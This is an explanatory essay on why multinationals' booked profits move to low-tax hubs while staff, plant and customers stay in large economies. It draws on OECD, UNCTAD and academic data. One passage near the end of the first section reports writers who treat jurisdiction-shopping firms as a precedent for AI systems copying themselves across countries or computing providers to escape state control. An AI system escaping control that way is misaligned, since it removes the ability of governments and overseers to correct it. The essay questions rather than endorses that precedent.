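# Why multinational firms stay tied to large markets while their profits move on paper, and whether AI systems would be tied in the same way

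## What does it mean to say that a company is anchored to a country?

A company is anchored to a country if it has things there that it needs and could not easily get elsewhere. Testing whether a multinational is anchored takes some care, because a multinational is a group of companies under common control that operates in more than one country. The company at the top is the parent, and the companies it controls are its affiliates. Multinationals report much of their profit in small countries with low taxes, and can move it there within a single financial year, while most of their staff, factories and customers stay in large economies.

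A multinational such as Toyota or Nestlé is legally hundreds of separate companies, each with its own registration and accounts, and each able to own property, sign contracts and sue. In *Increasingly complex ownership structures of multinational enterprises poses new challenges* (2016), UNCTAD, the United Nations body for trade and development, examined the 100 multinationals that rank highest on its index of foreign assets, sales and employment. On average, each group had more than 500 affiliates in more than 50 countries. About 20 of these affiliates were holding companies, which exist to own other companies, and almost 70 were in offshore investment hubs, through which groups route money to other places.

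Multinationals often own their foreign affiliates through chains of companies. A factory in one country may belong to a holding company in a second, which belongs to another in a third, which belongs to the parent. More than 40 per cent of foreign affiliates worldwide were in chains that crossed several borders, and these chains involved three jurisdictions on average. For the largest groups, the share was 60 per cent. About 1 per cent of foreign affiliates had their ultimate owner in the country where they operated.

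Some of these chains serve purposes other than avoiding tax. UNCTAD's *World Investment Report 2016*, the source of these figures, warns that business reasons and other reasons for the layers often occur together and are hard to separate. Some layers provide legal protection, because investment treaties let a foreign investor bring a claim against a state before an arbitration panel. Intermediate companies filed about a third of all such claims. An address can therefore have legal effects even if nobody works there.

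### Five answers to one question

A multinational's location can mean at least five things: where the parent is registered, where it is resident for tax, where its managers work, where its staff and plant are, and where its customers are. These are all in the same town for a bakery with one shop, but they can be on different continents for a large group.

Registration is the easiest to change. It determines which state's company law applies, and that law governs who may set up and run the company and what it must disclose about its owners. In *Algorithmic Entities*, a law review article about companies run by software, LoPucki (2018) lists four ways for a company to move its registration between jurisdictions, none of which requires moving assets or operations. In the simplest, the owners form a new company in the destination, and the old company transfers everything it has to the new one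 and dissolves. Of the eight jurisdictions whose law LoPucki checked, including the Cayman Islands, Germany and India, six offered at least one way to move a registration in and one way to move it out, while China and Japan offered neither.

Some states try to keep registration and business together. Several European countries have followed the real seat doctrine, under which a business must incorporate where its administrative centre is. California applies parts of its company law to companies registered elsewhere if their main business is in California. But in 1999 the European Court of Justice greatly weakened the real seat doctrine within the European Union by ruling that a company called Centros could carry on its entire business in Denmark. Its founders had registered it in the United Kingdom, where it did no business.

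Tax residence has separate rules, which each state sets for itself. Under HMRC's *INTM120030*, a page of the British tax authority's manual, a company is resident in the UK if it is incorporated there or if the central management and control of its business is there. The leading case on the second test concerned De Beers, the diamond company. De Beers was registered and had its main operations in South Africa, but its controlling board exercised its powers in the UK. The court ruled that a company resides "where the central management and control actually abides", which made De Beers resident in Britain.

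A court may look past a company's constitution to who actually runs it. HMRC's *INTM120060* describes a later case, the Unit Construction decision of 1959, about African subsidiaries of a British parent. Their constitutions gave control to their own boards and required those boards to meet outside the UK, but in practice the parent's board made all the important decisions. The court treated the subsidiaries as resident in the UK, although their constitutions gave the parent no right to run them. Because states use different tests, a company can also be resident in two countries at once, or in none. HMRC's *INTM120100* notes that a company with its central management in a foreign country is not always resident there. If one state looks only at registration and another only at management, a company registered in the second and managed from the first is resident in neither.

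Moving the place where a board takes its decisions can take as little as a change in the directors' travel plans, but moving a head office where several thousand managers work means moving their households too. Even so, Desai (2009) observed that companies had begun to split up the functions of headquarters and place them in different countries, so that a firm's legal home, its financial home and the homes of its managerial talent no longer need to be in the same country. Desai thought it was becoming hard to defend the usual picture of a firm that keeps its headquarters together in the country where it began.

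Staff, plant and customers are harder to move on paper than profits. If a group invoices German customers through an Irish affiliate, the sale may appear in Irish accounts, but the customers are still in Germany and the goods still have to reach them. Economists call employment, tangible assets and sales to outside customers "real activity".

A tax inversion changes a company's legal nationality while leaving its operations, in the US and abroad, largely as they were. In the Harvard Gazette interview *Getting a handle on inversion* (2014), Desai describes the simple form, in which a US parent swaps roles with its subsidiary in a low-tax country. The tax benefit was considerable because the US then taxed its companies' worldwide income at a nominal 35 per cent. Congress made the simple form harder in 2004, and companies then had to merge with a foreign partner to invert. The interview cites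 a press count of 22 companies that had announced inversions since 2011. Desai saw these later deals as more substantive than the early ones, and worried that well-paid headquarters jobs might follow the legal address abroad.

### An invented firm

A hypothetical shoe company has all its customers and staff, and its only factory, in one large country. It earns 100 a year from selling shoes and spends 60 on wages, leather and rent, which leaves a profit of 40. The country taxes profit at 25 per cent, so the company pays 10 and keeps 30.

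Now the owners set up an affiliate on an island that does not tax profit and transfer the brand (the name, logo and registered trademarks) to it. The shoe company then licenses the brand from the affiliate for a royalty of 30 a year. For simplicity, suppose there is no separate tax on the transfer or the royalty payment, and the affiliate has no costs.

| | Before the licence | After the licence |
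|---|---|---|
| Sales to customers in the large country | 100 | 100 |
| Wages, leather and rent | 60 | 60 |
| Royalty to the island affiliate | 0 | 30 |
| Profit booked in the large country | 40 | 10 |
| Profit booked on the island | 0 | 30 |
| Group profit before tax | 40 | 40 |
| Tax paid in the large country | 10 | 2.5 |
| Tax paid on the island | 0 | 0 |
| Group profit after tax | 30 | 37.5 |

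The royalty counts as a cost in the large country, so the profit booked there drops from 40 to 10, and the other 30 is booked as income on the island. The group's total profit before tax is still 40, because one part of the group is paying another. The group gains only from tax, saving 7.5 a year because 30 of its profit is no longer taxed at 25 per cent.

The same people still make the same shoes, and the same customers still buy them. But if we locate the firm by its booked profit, meaning the profit that its accounts assign to each country, three quarters of the firm is on an island where it employs nobody. Moving booked profit to a low-tax country without moving the matching staff, plant and customers is called profit shifting.

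Real corporate groups have used arrangements like this. When the European Commission opened an inquiry into the Dutch tax treatment of Inter IKEA, it described a licence fee that a company in the Netherlands paid to an affiliate in Luxembourg for rights it needed to run the IKEA franchise business. The fee cut the Dutch company's taxable profit, and the Luxembourg affiliate paid no tax on what it received, under a special regime that expired at the end of 2010. Tax law generally requires affiliates to charge each other the arm's-length price, which is what unrelated companies would have agreed. The Commission doubted that the fee met this standard, though it was only opening the case and had not made a finding. The owners in the shoe example face the same limit. They cannot simply pick 30, because the large country's tax office can dispute the figure.

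The owners could go further and make the island affiliate the parent of the whole group, then fly the directors there for board meetings. The group's registration, most of its booked profit, and perhaps its tax residence would then be on the island, but the factory and the shops would still be in the large country.

### What a tie is

If the island ends its tax exemption, the owners move the brand to another island and pay some legal fees. If the large country withdraws market access, its permission to sell to customers in its territory, sales fall from 100 to zero. The 30 on the island disappears too, because the royalty came out of those sales.

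A tie is anything a firm needs that a particular state can withhold and that is costly to replace elsewhere. The shoe company's customers meet both conditions. The island's exemption meets only the first, because other islands offer the same one. A secret recipe may be impossible to replace, but it isn't a tie if no state can take it away.

A company can be tied to a country in four main ways. It may need customers there, and the state can close its market. It may have staff and plant there; the state can seize or close a factory, and a trained workforce and its nearby suppliers take years to rebuild. It may also depend on the country's law and courts to give its contracts and patents value. The island affiliate's trademark is valuable only because judges in the large country will stop other people from using it. Finally, a company may rely on its home state, where the parent is based, to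 negotiate for it abroad or rescue it in a crisis.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

People who say that multinationals are anchored to a country may mean that firms do not move, that they could not move, or that states can therefore control them, and each claim needs its own evidence.

Employment and sales figures can show whether firms move, but the fact that a firm has stayed doesn't explain why. A shoe company may have been in the same town for thirty years because leaving would ruin it, or because it never had a reason to leave.

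Saying that firms could not move means that moving would cost them a lot, and how much depends on their alternatives. The shoe company earns 37.5 a year after tax. If it could earn 25 a year by starting again in another country, staying is worth 12.5 a year to it, plus the cost of moving. It will accept a new demand from the large country that costs less than that, and leave over one that costs more. If it has no alternative, it will accept demands costing up to the full 37.5 a year before it prefers to close.

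To control a firm, a government also has to know what the firm is doing, want to stop it, and be ready to bear the loss if the firm defies it. LoPucki notes that a state can seize whatever assets and operations remain in its territory, and can make compliance a condition of doing business there. But governments have made little use of this power to decide who may run a foreign-registered company and what it must disclose, mostly leaving those matters to the law of the place of registration. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) is more pessimistic about enforcement in general. It argues that large corporations cross borders easily, while the agencies that police them are small, short of money and confined to their own territory, and that many governments are customers of the firms they are supposed to hold to account. Its account of enforcement is persuasive, but it overstates how easily corporations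 move, because factories do not cross borders as easily as registrations and booked profit.

This matters to writers on AI risk because LoPucki treats firms that shop for jurisdictions as a precedent for AI systems that copy themselves into several countries and escape any one state's control. *Human Indignity* (2018) follows the same argument, and *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) also describes such an escape as possible for AI agents that can migrate between computing providers. The precedent holds only if the firms moved some of their actual operations, not just what exists on paper.

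## How far do booked profits depart from where people and plant are?

Large multinationals book a quarter of their foreign profits in countries where they have 6 per cent of their foreign employees. These figures come from country-by-country reports, the yearly filings in which groups with revenue of at least EUR 750 million list their profits, tax, staff and tangible assets in each country. A group normally files its report with the tax authority in the parent's country. Governments add up the reports and send the totals, without company names, to the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that coordinates international tax rules.

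The OECD's *Corporate Tax Statistics* (2026), published in July, covers more than 9,400 groups for the 2023 financial year, although only 60 of the 109 jurisdictions that require the reports sent in totals. It groups countries by income, except for 29 investment hubs, which it counts separately. A country is a hub, whatever its tax rate, if its stock of inward foreign direct investment, meaning what foreign companies have invested in businesses there, exceeds 150 per cent of its GDP.

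| Multinationals' foreign activity, 2023 | Investment hubs | High-income countries | Middle-income countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of profits | 25% | 30% | 28% |
| Share of employees | 6% | 36% | 44% |
| Share of tangible assets | 15% | 41% | 30% |
| Share of tax accrued | 14% | 44% | 29% |
| Profit share divided by employee share | 4.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Profit share divided by asset share | 1.7 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
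| Median revenue per employee (USD) | 1,811,000 | 477,000 | 211,000 |

Profit per employee is about five times as high in hubs as in high-income countries, and profit per dollar of tangible assets is a little over twice as high. Tax per dollar of profit is less than half as high in hubs.

Median revenue per employee in hubs is 3.8 times the figure for high-income countries. Part of this gap may be genuine, with companies in hubs using more capital or having more productive workers. But the revenue includes sales to other companies in the same group, which make up over 30 per cent of revenue in hubs, compared with a median of 20 per cent in high-income countries. The most common activity of companies in hubs is holding shares in other companies, which requires few employees.

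### Why the 2022 figures look so different

In the OECD's *Corporate Tax Statistics* (2025), which covers 2022, hubs had 18 per cent of foreign profits. Their share was seven points higher in 2023, but much of the increase comes from better labelling. The share of profits outside hubs, high-income countries and middle-income countries fell from about 34 per cent in 2022 to 17 per cent in 2023. This remainder includes profits in low-income countries, profits of companies with no tax residence anywhere, and profits that governments reported only by continent or as a single foreign total.

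The remainder shrank partly because of a change in the United Kingdom's reporting. It reported its multinationals' activity by continent for 2022 but for 215 jurisdictions for 2023, so any profits that British multinationals had in hubs now appear as hub profits. If we count only the profits in the three groups, the hubs' share rises from 27 to 30 per cent, and their share of employees from 6 to 7 per cent. Even this smaller rise in the profit share may have occurred because the set of profits that governments could assign to a country changed.

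The 2025 edition reported that hubs' share of multinational profits had fallen from 31.9 per cent in 2017 to 18.9 per cent in 2022, and suggested that companies might be shifting less profit. Changes in how governments and companies report could also have produced part of the fall.

These shares cover only foreign activity, and multinationals do most of their business at home. In 2022, group companies in the parent's home country earned 59 per cent of multinationals' revenue from outside customers (USD 45 trillion of USD 76 trillion). Most profits, assets and employees were also at home, although only about a third of legal entities were. The reports assign revenue to the country where the company that earns it is resident for tax, so they don't show how much a group sells to customers in its home region. For example, a German carmaker's exports count as German revenue.

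If multinationals still booked most of their profits at home in 2023, the foreign profits they booked in hubs were less than an eighth of their total profits. That is still a lot of money to book in places with so few employees.

### How much profit would be there without shifting?

Some companies in hubs make ordinary profits from ordinary work, so the OECD's shares don't measure how much profit companies have shifted. *The Missing Profits of Nations* (Tørsløv, Wier and Zucman, 2022) estimates that amount for 2015 by comparing companies' profits with the wages they pay. It covers 41 tax havens, almost all of them places where US-owned companies pay less than 15 per cent of their profits in tax.

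In each haven, the three economists separated companies with majority foreign owners from local companies. National accounts give the profits and wages of all companies in a country, and newer statistics give them for foreign-owned companies alone. Subtracting the second from the first gives the figures for local companies, which include multinationals whose parent is in the haven. Some small havens publish no figures for foreign-owned companies, so the economists estimated them from records of investment income and from US data.

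In high-tax countries, local companies typically make 30 to 40 cents of profit for each dollar they pay in wages, and foreign-owned companies make about 20 to 30 cents. Local companies in havens make 34 cents. But foreign-owned companies in havens make USD 2.77, and in Ireland they make USD 8.

The last step is to assume that, without profit shifting, foreign-owned companies in a haven would make as much profit per dollar of wages as local ones do. Anything above that counts as shifted:

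shifted profit = (foreign-owned profit-to-wage ratio − local profit-to-wage ratio) × wages paid by foreign-owned companies

In Ireland, local companies make 68 cents of profit per dollar of wages, while foreign-owned companies make USD 8. The difference of USD 7.32 counts as shifted profit. Across all havens, shifted profits total USD 616 billion, or 36 per cent of the profits that multinationals made outside their home countries. US multinationals shifted more than half of their foreign profits, and others about a quarter. The total is about 5 per cent of corporate profits worldwide, since most companies are local and multinationals also earn profits at home.

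The estimate depends on the comparison with local companies. Foreign-owned companies might make more profit because they are larger or more productive, or because they face less competition. To allow for size, productivity and foreign ownership, Tørsløv and colleagues added 45 cents per dollar of wages to the normal level of profit, which cut the total to USD 506 billion. Their estimates range from 22 per cent of multinationals' foreign profits under the most cautious assumptions to 43 per cent under the least cautious.

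They also made a second estimate from different data, by measuring how far havens' receipts for services and interest exceeded normal levels. It came to USD 646 billion, close to the first. They overstate how well the two methods agree for individual havens. For Luxembourg, one gives USD 47 billion and the other USD 88 billion.

An earlier version of the paper, by Tørsløv, Wier and Zucman (2018), gives an extreme example. Alphabet, Google's parent, reported USD 19.2 billion of revenue in Bermuda in 2016, although it had almost no workers or tangible assets there. The figure measures revenue rather than profit, but people elsewhere clearly did the work that earned the money.

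### What changed after the 2017 US tax reform

Alphabet later moved this income to the United States. By the end of 2019, it had begun licensing intellectual property from the United States that it had previously licensed from Bermuda. Garcia-Bernardo, Janský and Zucman (2025), in *Did the Tax Cuts and Jobs Act Reduce Profit Shifting*, examined whether other US companies had done the same after the 2017 reform, which cut the federal tax rate on profits from 35 to 21 per cent. The reform also introduced a tax on lightly taxed foreign income and a reduced rate for companies that earn money abroad from intellectual property kept in the United States.

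The share of profits that US companies booked abroad fell by 1 to 5 percentage points between 2017 and 2020, depending on the data source. Most of the fall came from six companies that moved intellectual property back to the United States: Alphabet, Microsoft, Facebook, Cisco, Qualcomm and Nike. If these six had kept booking the same share of their profits abroad as before the reform, the foreign share for all US companies would have been 2.8 points higher in 2020. About 90 per cent of large, profitable listed companies made no big change.

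The reform may not be the only cause. Ireland was closing the legal arrangement that let Alphabet book income in Bermuda, so Alphabet would probably have moved its intellectual property anyway, though perhaps not to the United States.

The profits that stayed abroad were still concentrated in havens, which had about half of US multinationals' foreign profits throughout 2015–2020. Havens had only 4 to 9 per cent of these companies' foreign employees and 18 to 23 per cent of their foreign tangible assets, and neither share changed much. The study is a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, and Zucman worked on both it and the 2022 estimate. Its data end before many countries began to apply a global minimum tax in 2024, so they can't be used to judge whether that tax has worked.

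### Counting the same profit twice

Critics have argued that researchers overstate the profit in havens because they count some of it twice. A subsidiary's profit can appear again in the accounts of a company that owns it. Blouin and Robinson (2020), in *Double counting accounting*, give the example of a US parent that owns a Dutch company, which owns a German one. The Dutch company earns USD 45 from its own business, and the German company earns USD 280.

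In the US government's survey of multinationals, the Dutch company includes its share of the German company's profit in its own net income. The Dutch company reports 325 and the German company reports 280, for a total of 605, although the group earned only 325 abroad. Another US data series, direct investment income, counts the 325 once but assigns all of it to the Netherlands. In either case, the Netherlands appears to have USD 280 of profit that the group earned in Germany.

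The correction lowers the estimates substantially. Zucman had estimated that about 55 per cent of US multinationals' foreign profits in 2013 were in six havens. Blouin and Robinson got 35 per cent after assigning profits to the countries where companies earned them. The economist Kimberly Clausing had estimated that profit shifting cost the United States 30 to 45 per cent of its corporate tax revenue. Blouin and Robinson recalculated this as 4 to 8 per cent.

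Country-by-country reports have a similar problem with dividends. If the German company pays the Dutch one a dividend of USD 10, the Dutch company may report a profit of 55 instead of 45. In November 2019 the OECD told companies to leave dividends from within the group out of their reported profits, but it expected the data to take several years to improve and still warns that the 2023 profits may include them. In *Accounting for the Profits of Multinational Enterprises* (2019, still being revised in 2024), Blouin and Robinson extend their criticism to many other sources of data on multinationals.

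Tørsløv and colleagues reply that their 2022 estimate uses a measure of profit that leaves out income from subsidiaries, so it doesn't count the German profit twice. This answers the main objection. Blouin and Robinson themselves consider that measure better than Zucman's earlier one, though they prefer their own because the two measures can differ widely for a single country.

Garcia-Bernardo and colleagues also removed double counting and concluded that havens had about half of US multinationals' foreign profits. The share was about 45 per cent on the measure that leaves out income from subsidiaries. This is still higher than Blouin and Robinson's 35 per cent, but it covers later years and more havens. Even 35 per cent is almost four times the highest estimate of the havens' share of employees.

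Blouin and Robinson also point out that studies of individual companies find less profit shifting. A review of such studies suggests that if a country cut its tax rate from 35 to 25 per cent, a company there would report about 8 per cent more profit. Tørsløv and colleagues answer that these studies often use a database that misses most of the relevant profits. It shows EUR 55.3 billion of worldwide profit for Apple in 2016, but the profits it lists for Apple's subsidiaries add up to only EUR 2 billion. This is a good reason to distrust low estimates from that database, but it doesn't show that the high estimates are right.

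### Is profit from a patent only paper profit?

Another objection is that researchers assume what they are trying to prove. Hodge raises it against the 2018 version of the paper in *The “Missing Profits of Nations” Mistakes Tax Competition for Tax Evasion*, an article for the Tax Foundation, a Washington think tank. That version counted buildings and machines as capital but not patents, software or brands. If a company in a low-tax country earns a lot from a patent, its profit looks too high for its capital and wages, and the method counts the excess as shifted.

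Hodge compares Facebook, which had around 25,000 employees and a market value of over USD 500 billion, with General Motors, which had roughly 180,000 employees and a value of just over USD 50 billion. Facebook would seem to be taking profits from General Motors if judged by its wage bill. Hodge adds that owners of intellectual property need a higher return because it loses about 24 per cent of its value a year, compared with 2.6 per cent for commercial buildings.

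He is right that patents are real capital, and that high profits with few employees don't prove tax avoidance. The 2022 article partly addresses this by comparing US-owned companies in havens with US-owned companies elsewhere. In 2015, those in havens made USD 3.46 of profit per dollar of wages, against 46 cents elsewhere. A large gap remained after the researchers allowed for industry, tangible capital and research spending. But the comparison covers only seven haven countries or regions, and the gap was not statistically clear before 2014.

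Where researchers work is better evidence. In 2014, only 8 per cent of the research staff in US multinationals' foreign affiliates worked in havens, so most of the people who could have developed the valuable patents worked elsewhere. Hodge himself cites an EU study which found that patent boxes (low tax rates on income from intellectual property) in most cases led companies to move their patents without a matching increase in inventors or research.

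A gap between where profits are booked and where people work doesn't settle who should get the profit. If an Irish affiliate paid a fair price for a patent developed in California, it has a reasonable claim to what the patent earns, and calling that profit "shifted" is a judgement about tax. The gap still exists in that case, because the profit is booked in Ireland while the inventors are in California.

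Hodge also objects to treating the Netherlands and Belgium as havens alongside the Cayman Islands. The published estimates partly support him. Under the most cautious assumptions, the profit shifted to the Netherlands falls from USD 57 billion to 6 billion, and Belgium's falls from 13 billion to zero, while Ireland's falls only from 106 billion to 84 billion.

### What survives the corrections

We can test the OECD's 2023 figures by calculating how much double counting would close the gap. If all of it is in the hubs, about four fifths of the profit reported there would have to be double counted to bring the hubs' share of profits down to 6 per cent, their share of employees. A little under half would have to be double counted to bring it down to 15 per cent, their share of tangible assets.

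Blouin and Robinson's correction for 2013 removed just over a third of the profit in havens. The same proportional cut in the 2023 data would leave hubs with 17.5 per cent of foreign profits. That is still about three times their share of employees, but only slightly more than their share of tangible assets.

The gap between profits and people therefore remains even after a large correction, while the gap between profits and plant might not. US multinationals have at least twice as large a share of their foreign plant in havens as they do of their foreign staff, so some of what they have there is physical. The claim by Tørsløv and colleagues in their 2018 paper that "Machines don't move to low-tax places; paper profits do" is therefore too strong.

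## Do the largest firms sell and invest mainly in their home region?

Most of the largest companies sell mainly in their home region, the part of the world where the parent is based, although the pattern is weaker than it was twenty years ago. The evidence comes from the regional sales figures in companies' annual reports, which researchers in international business use because country-by-country reports don't show where a multinational's customers are.

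Alan Rugman and Alain Verbeke started this line of research in 2004. At the time, many scholars expected large companies to become global as governments removed barriers to trade and investment. Verbeke, Oh and Jain (2025) recall in *What is the future of regional multinational enterprises?* that the result was a surprise.

### How the 2004 study sorted companies

Rugman and Verbeke studied the 2002 Fortune Global 500, a list of the world's 500 largest companies by revenue, and divided the world into North America, Europe and Asia-Pacific. They could calculate the home region's share of 2001 sales for 380 companies, and it averaged 71.9 per cent. They had enough detail on 365 of these to sort them into four groups.

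| Group | Rule | Companies | Average share of sales in home region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home-regional | At least 50% of sales in the home region | 320 | 80.3% |
| Bi-regional | At least 20% in each of two regions, under 50% in any one | 25 | 42.0% |
| Host-regional | More than 50% in a region other than the home region | 11 | 30.9% |
| Global | At least 20% in each of the three regions, under 50% in any one | 9 | 38.3% |

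*Global, Local, or Regional?* (Verbeke and Geisler Asmussen, 2016) lists the nine global companies as Canon, Coca-Cola, Flextronics, IBM, Intel, LVMH, Nokia, Philips and Sony. McDonald's was not among them, because it made less than 15 per cent of its sales in Asia.

The missing companies probably don't explain the result. Many of the companies that Rugman and Verbeke could not classify had no sales outside their home region, so including them would have made the largest group even larger.

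Verbeke, Oh and Jain justify the 50 per cent threshold by arguing that a board will usually prioritise the region that brings in more than half of the company's sales. They justify the 20 per cent threshold by arguing that a company with that share of its sales in a foreign region has done well against local rivals. Both arguments are plausible, but they don't rule out thresholds of 45 and 15 per cent instead.

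Later work measured assets as well as sales. Verbeke and Geisler Asmussen report that in 2007 the largest multinationals had 78 per cent of their assets and 75.5 per cent of their sales in their home region, so their investment was about as concentrated there as their sales.

But asset figures cover only what a company owns. Nike was too small for the Fortune list, but Rugman and Verbeke discussed it as a special case. It made 58 per cent of its sales in the Americas and had about 22,000 employees, more than half of them in the United States. Yet 99 per cent of its products came from other countries, mainly in Asia, where independent contractors employed about 660,000 people to make them. The contractors own the factories, so these don't appear among Nike's assets. A company may depend on a distant region for its supplies even if its sales and assets are mostly in its home region.

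### One company under three sets of rules

Suppose a US pump maker has sales of 100, with 40 in the United States, 6 in Canada and Mexico, 30 in Europe, 17 in Asia-Pacific and 7 in the rest of the world. Its home region accounts for 46, which is less than half. Europe passes the 20 per cent threshold but Asia-Pacific doesn't, so the company is bi-regional under the 2004 rules.

| Threshold for the home region | Threshold for a significant presence | Label |
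|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | Bi-regional |
| 50% | 15% | Global |
| 45% | 20% | Home-regional |

The pump maker has the same customers in every row, but its classification changes to global if one threshold moves by five points and to home-regional if the other does.

Thomas Osegowitsch and André Sammartino raised this problem in *Reassessing (home-)regionalisation* (2008). When they reclassified the companies under different rules, a significant share became bi-regional or global, and they called the original results "far from robust".

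One of their schemes used a threshold of 10 per cent. The drug company Glaxo reported 28.6 per cent of its 2001 sales in Europe and 49.2 per cent in the United States, but did not disclose where it made the rest. The original rules classed it as bi-regional. The 10 per cent threshold would probably make it global, because its Asian sales very likely exceeded that level.

They also counted sales in dollars. Of 219 companies with enough data, 97 sold more than USD 1 billion a year in each of the two regions outside their home region. The average company in the 2004 study had sales of about USD 29 billion. For a company of that size, USD 1 billion is between 3 and 4 per cent of sales, and losing it would hurt the company but not ruin it.

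Rugman and Verbeke replied that changing the thresholds did not affect their conclusions, because very few companies were global. A recent study of 38 large Swiss companies, *Asymmetries in Firm-Level Globalization* (Verbeke, Eschmann and Gugler, 2025), suggests that they were too confident. When the companies were classified by sales, 17 were global with a lower threshold of 15 per cent, eight with 20 per cent and two with 25 per cent.

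The number of home-regional companies stayed at 16 in all three tests because it depends on the 50 per cent threshold, which the researchers did not change. The average share of sales in the home region does not depend on a threshold, so the 2004 study's average of 71.9 per cent is better evidence than its count of nine global companies.

### Home region or home country?

Osegowitsch and Sammartino also point out another weakness of the average: it counts domestic sales as sales in the home region. The pump maker sells 60 abroad, but only 6 of that goes to Canada and Mexico. It looks fairly regional because the United States is so large, even though most of its foreign sales are on other continents.

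A Canadian company could have the same regional shares but sell most of its 46 to customers in the United States. Both companies would get the same label, although the Canadian one would depend mainly on a host state and the other on its home state. This difference matters more than the label if we want to know which governments can put pressure on a company.

John Dunning, an economist who studied multinationals, and two co-authors accepted the broad pattern in 2007 but explained it differently. Using data on the foreign direct investment of whole countries, they argued that investment is concentrated in certain regions mainly because GDP and trade are concentrated there, and that the pattern can arise without companies having a special regional strategy.

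Market size can't explain all of the concentration of sales in the home region. Osegowitsch and Sammartino note that the three regions together produce roughly 90 per cent of world output, so a company that spread its sales evenly among them would make about 30 per cent in each. The firms' actual share in their home region was more than twice that. Trade could explain some of the difference, since countries trade heavily with their neighbours, and domestic sales could explain more.

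Researchers still disagree about whether regions matter in themselves. Osegowitsch and Sammartino cite preliminary work by Walid Hejazi, which found that the distance between countries and differences in their size explained where US multinationals sell, and that adding regions to the model explained nothing more. Verbeke and Geisler Asmussen argue that the obstacles to business increase sharply at a region's border, because oceans, time zones, trade agreements and shared currencies reinforce one another. They also say that later studies with new methods confirmed the bias towards the home region. One of these studies used Geisler Asmussen's own index, which accounts for market size.

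If Dunning's explanation is right, the ties to large markets look stronger, because a company can drop a regional strategy that stops working but can't move its customers. A company that leaves an economy the size of the United States will find few others where it could sell as much.

### What has changed since 2001

The early evidence on trends seems contradictory. *Exploring Trends in Regionalisation* (Osegowitsch and Sammartino, 2007) found that the largest companies' sales were growing faster outside the home region than inside it. But *The dynamics of regional and global multinationals, 1999-2008*, which also used annual reports, found no trend towards globalisation and classed nearly 80 per cent of the largest companies as home-regional.

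A firm can sell mainly in its home region even while its sales elsewhere grow faster. Suppose a company makes 80 per cent of its sales in its home region, and those sales grow by 4 per cent a year while sales elsewhere grow by 8 per cent. After ten years, its sales elsewhere have more than doubled, but the home region still accounts for 73 per cent of the total, so it is still classed as a home-region firm.

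Rosa, Gugler and Verbeke (2020), in *Regional and Global Strategies of MNEs*, repeated the original study with the 2017 Fortune list and found 36 global companies, up from nine. Their share of the companies classified rose from 2.5 to 9.3 per cent. Many of the others were still home-regional, though less so than before.

ESCP's *Why most of the world’s biggest R&D spenders still rely on regional markets*, an article from a European business school, reports that most of these companies depend on their home region and only a small share have truly global sales. This is despite the fact that a patent or a design can earn money in many countries at once.

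Unlike the Fortune studies, the Swiss study measures sales, assets, staff and patents separately. It uses 2019 figures for the first three and patents from 2010 to 2019.

| Share of 38 Swiss companies | Sales | Assets | Staff | Patents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home-regional | 42.1% | 71.1% | 57.9% | 73.7% |
| Bi-regional | 28.9% | not known | 23.7% | 0% |
| Host-regional | 2.6% | not known | 5.3% | 13.2% |
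| Global | 21.1% | not known | 10.5% | 0% |
| Other | 5.3% | not known | 2.6% | 13.2% |

Most of the Swiss companies are home-regional by assets, staff and patents. By sales, only 16 of the 38 are home-regional, and half are bi-regional or global. The researchers' conclusion that most Swiss companies are home-regional therefore doesn't hold for sales.

The home-regional figures may even be too high. Because of how Swiss companies report, the home region includes the Middle East and Africa as well as Europe, and the sample includes some companies with little reason to sell abroad, such as the operator of Zurich's airport and two property firms. But Swiss companies outgrow their domestic market much sooner than American ones, so the difference between the Swiss and Fortune figures isn't evidence that companies in general have become more global.

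Sales are the most widely spread of the four measures. Swiss companies sell on several continents but keep more of their assets and staff near home. Patents are the most concentrated, and no company is global by that measure at any of the three thresholds. But Verbeke and colleagues acknowledge that headquarters may file patents for inventions made elsewhere, so some of the research may be more spread out than the patents are.

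The staff figures depend heavily on the definition of a global company. An earlier study of Swedish multinationals counted a company as global if at least 40 per cent of its employees worked outside the home region. Under that rule, the share of the Swiss companies counted as global would rise from 10.5 to 60.5 per cent. Many of them therefore have large workforces outside their home region, but a company could meet this looser rule with all of those employees in one country.

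Verbeke co-wrote the 2004 study and both updates, so the updates are not independent checks. But they report more global companies than the original did, so he probably did not choose his methods to protect the earlier result.

Verbeke, Oh and Jain expect regions to remain important, though their article reviews earlier research and offers no new count. They point to companies reorganising their supply chains as rich countries reduce their dependence on China, and to a 2022 US law that has encouraged car suppliers to consider investing in North America. They also expect the second Trump administration's tariffs to move some large-scale manufacturing into the United States. In all three cases, governments are influencing where companies operate.

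### A region is not a state

A home region usually cannot close its market, because no single authority controls it. The United States makes up most of the North American market, so for an American company the home region and the home state are nearly the same. Europe has dozens of states, but the European Union sets many of the rules for most of them. Verbeke, Oh and Jain describe the EU as a regional regulator of technology, citing its laws on digital markets, digital services and AI. Asia-Pacific has no comparable regulator.

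A company can also depend more on a foreign region than on its own. Ten of the 11 host-regional companies in the 2004 study, including Honda, had their headquarters in Europe or Asia-Pacific and made most of their sales in North America. Rugman and Verbeke thought the size of the US economy had attracted most of these companies.

Even global companies can depend heavily on one market. The Swiss drug company Roche counts as global by sales, but in 2019 it made 49.9 per cent of them in North America and only 21.6 per cent in its home region. Another tenth of a percentage point in North America would have made it host-regional. In the 2004 study, Coca-Cola made 24.9 per cent of its sales in Asia, and 74 per cent of those were in Japan, so Japan alone accounted for about 18 per cent of its worldwide sales.

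By definition, a global company makes at least a fifth of its sales in each of the three large regions, and so at least 60 per cent in the three combined. Coca-Cola made about 86 per cent of its sales there. These companies avoid relying on one region by selling in several large markets, and they could not replace those customers with customers in small low-tax countries.

A government that closes its market to a company could take away no more revenue than the company earns there. The pump maker would lose 40 of its 100 in sales if it lost access to the United States, and 30 if it lost access to Europe. It could depend less on the United States by selling more in Asia-Pacific, but it would then have more to lose there.

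## Why do staff and plant not follow the profits?

Moving a factory usually costs more than a lower tax rate saves, and a firm that has already moved its profits on paper has even less to gain from moving the factory. The textbook model of tax competition, in which states use low taxes to attract business, predicts otherwise.

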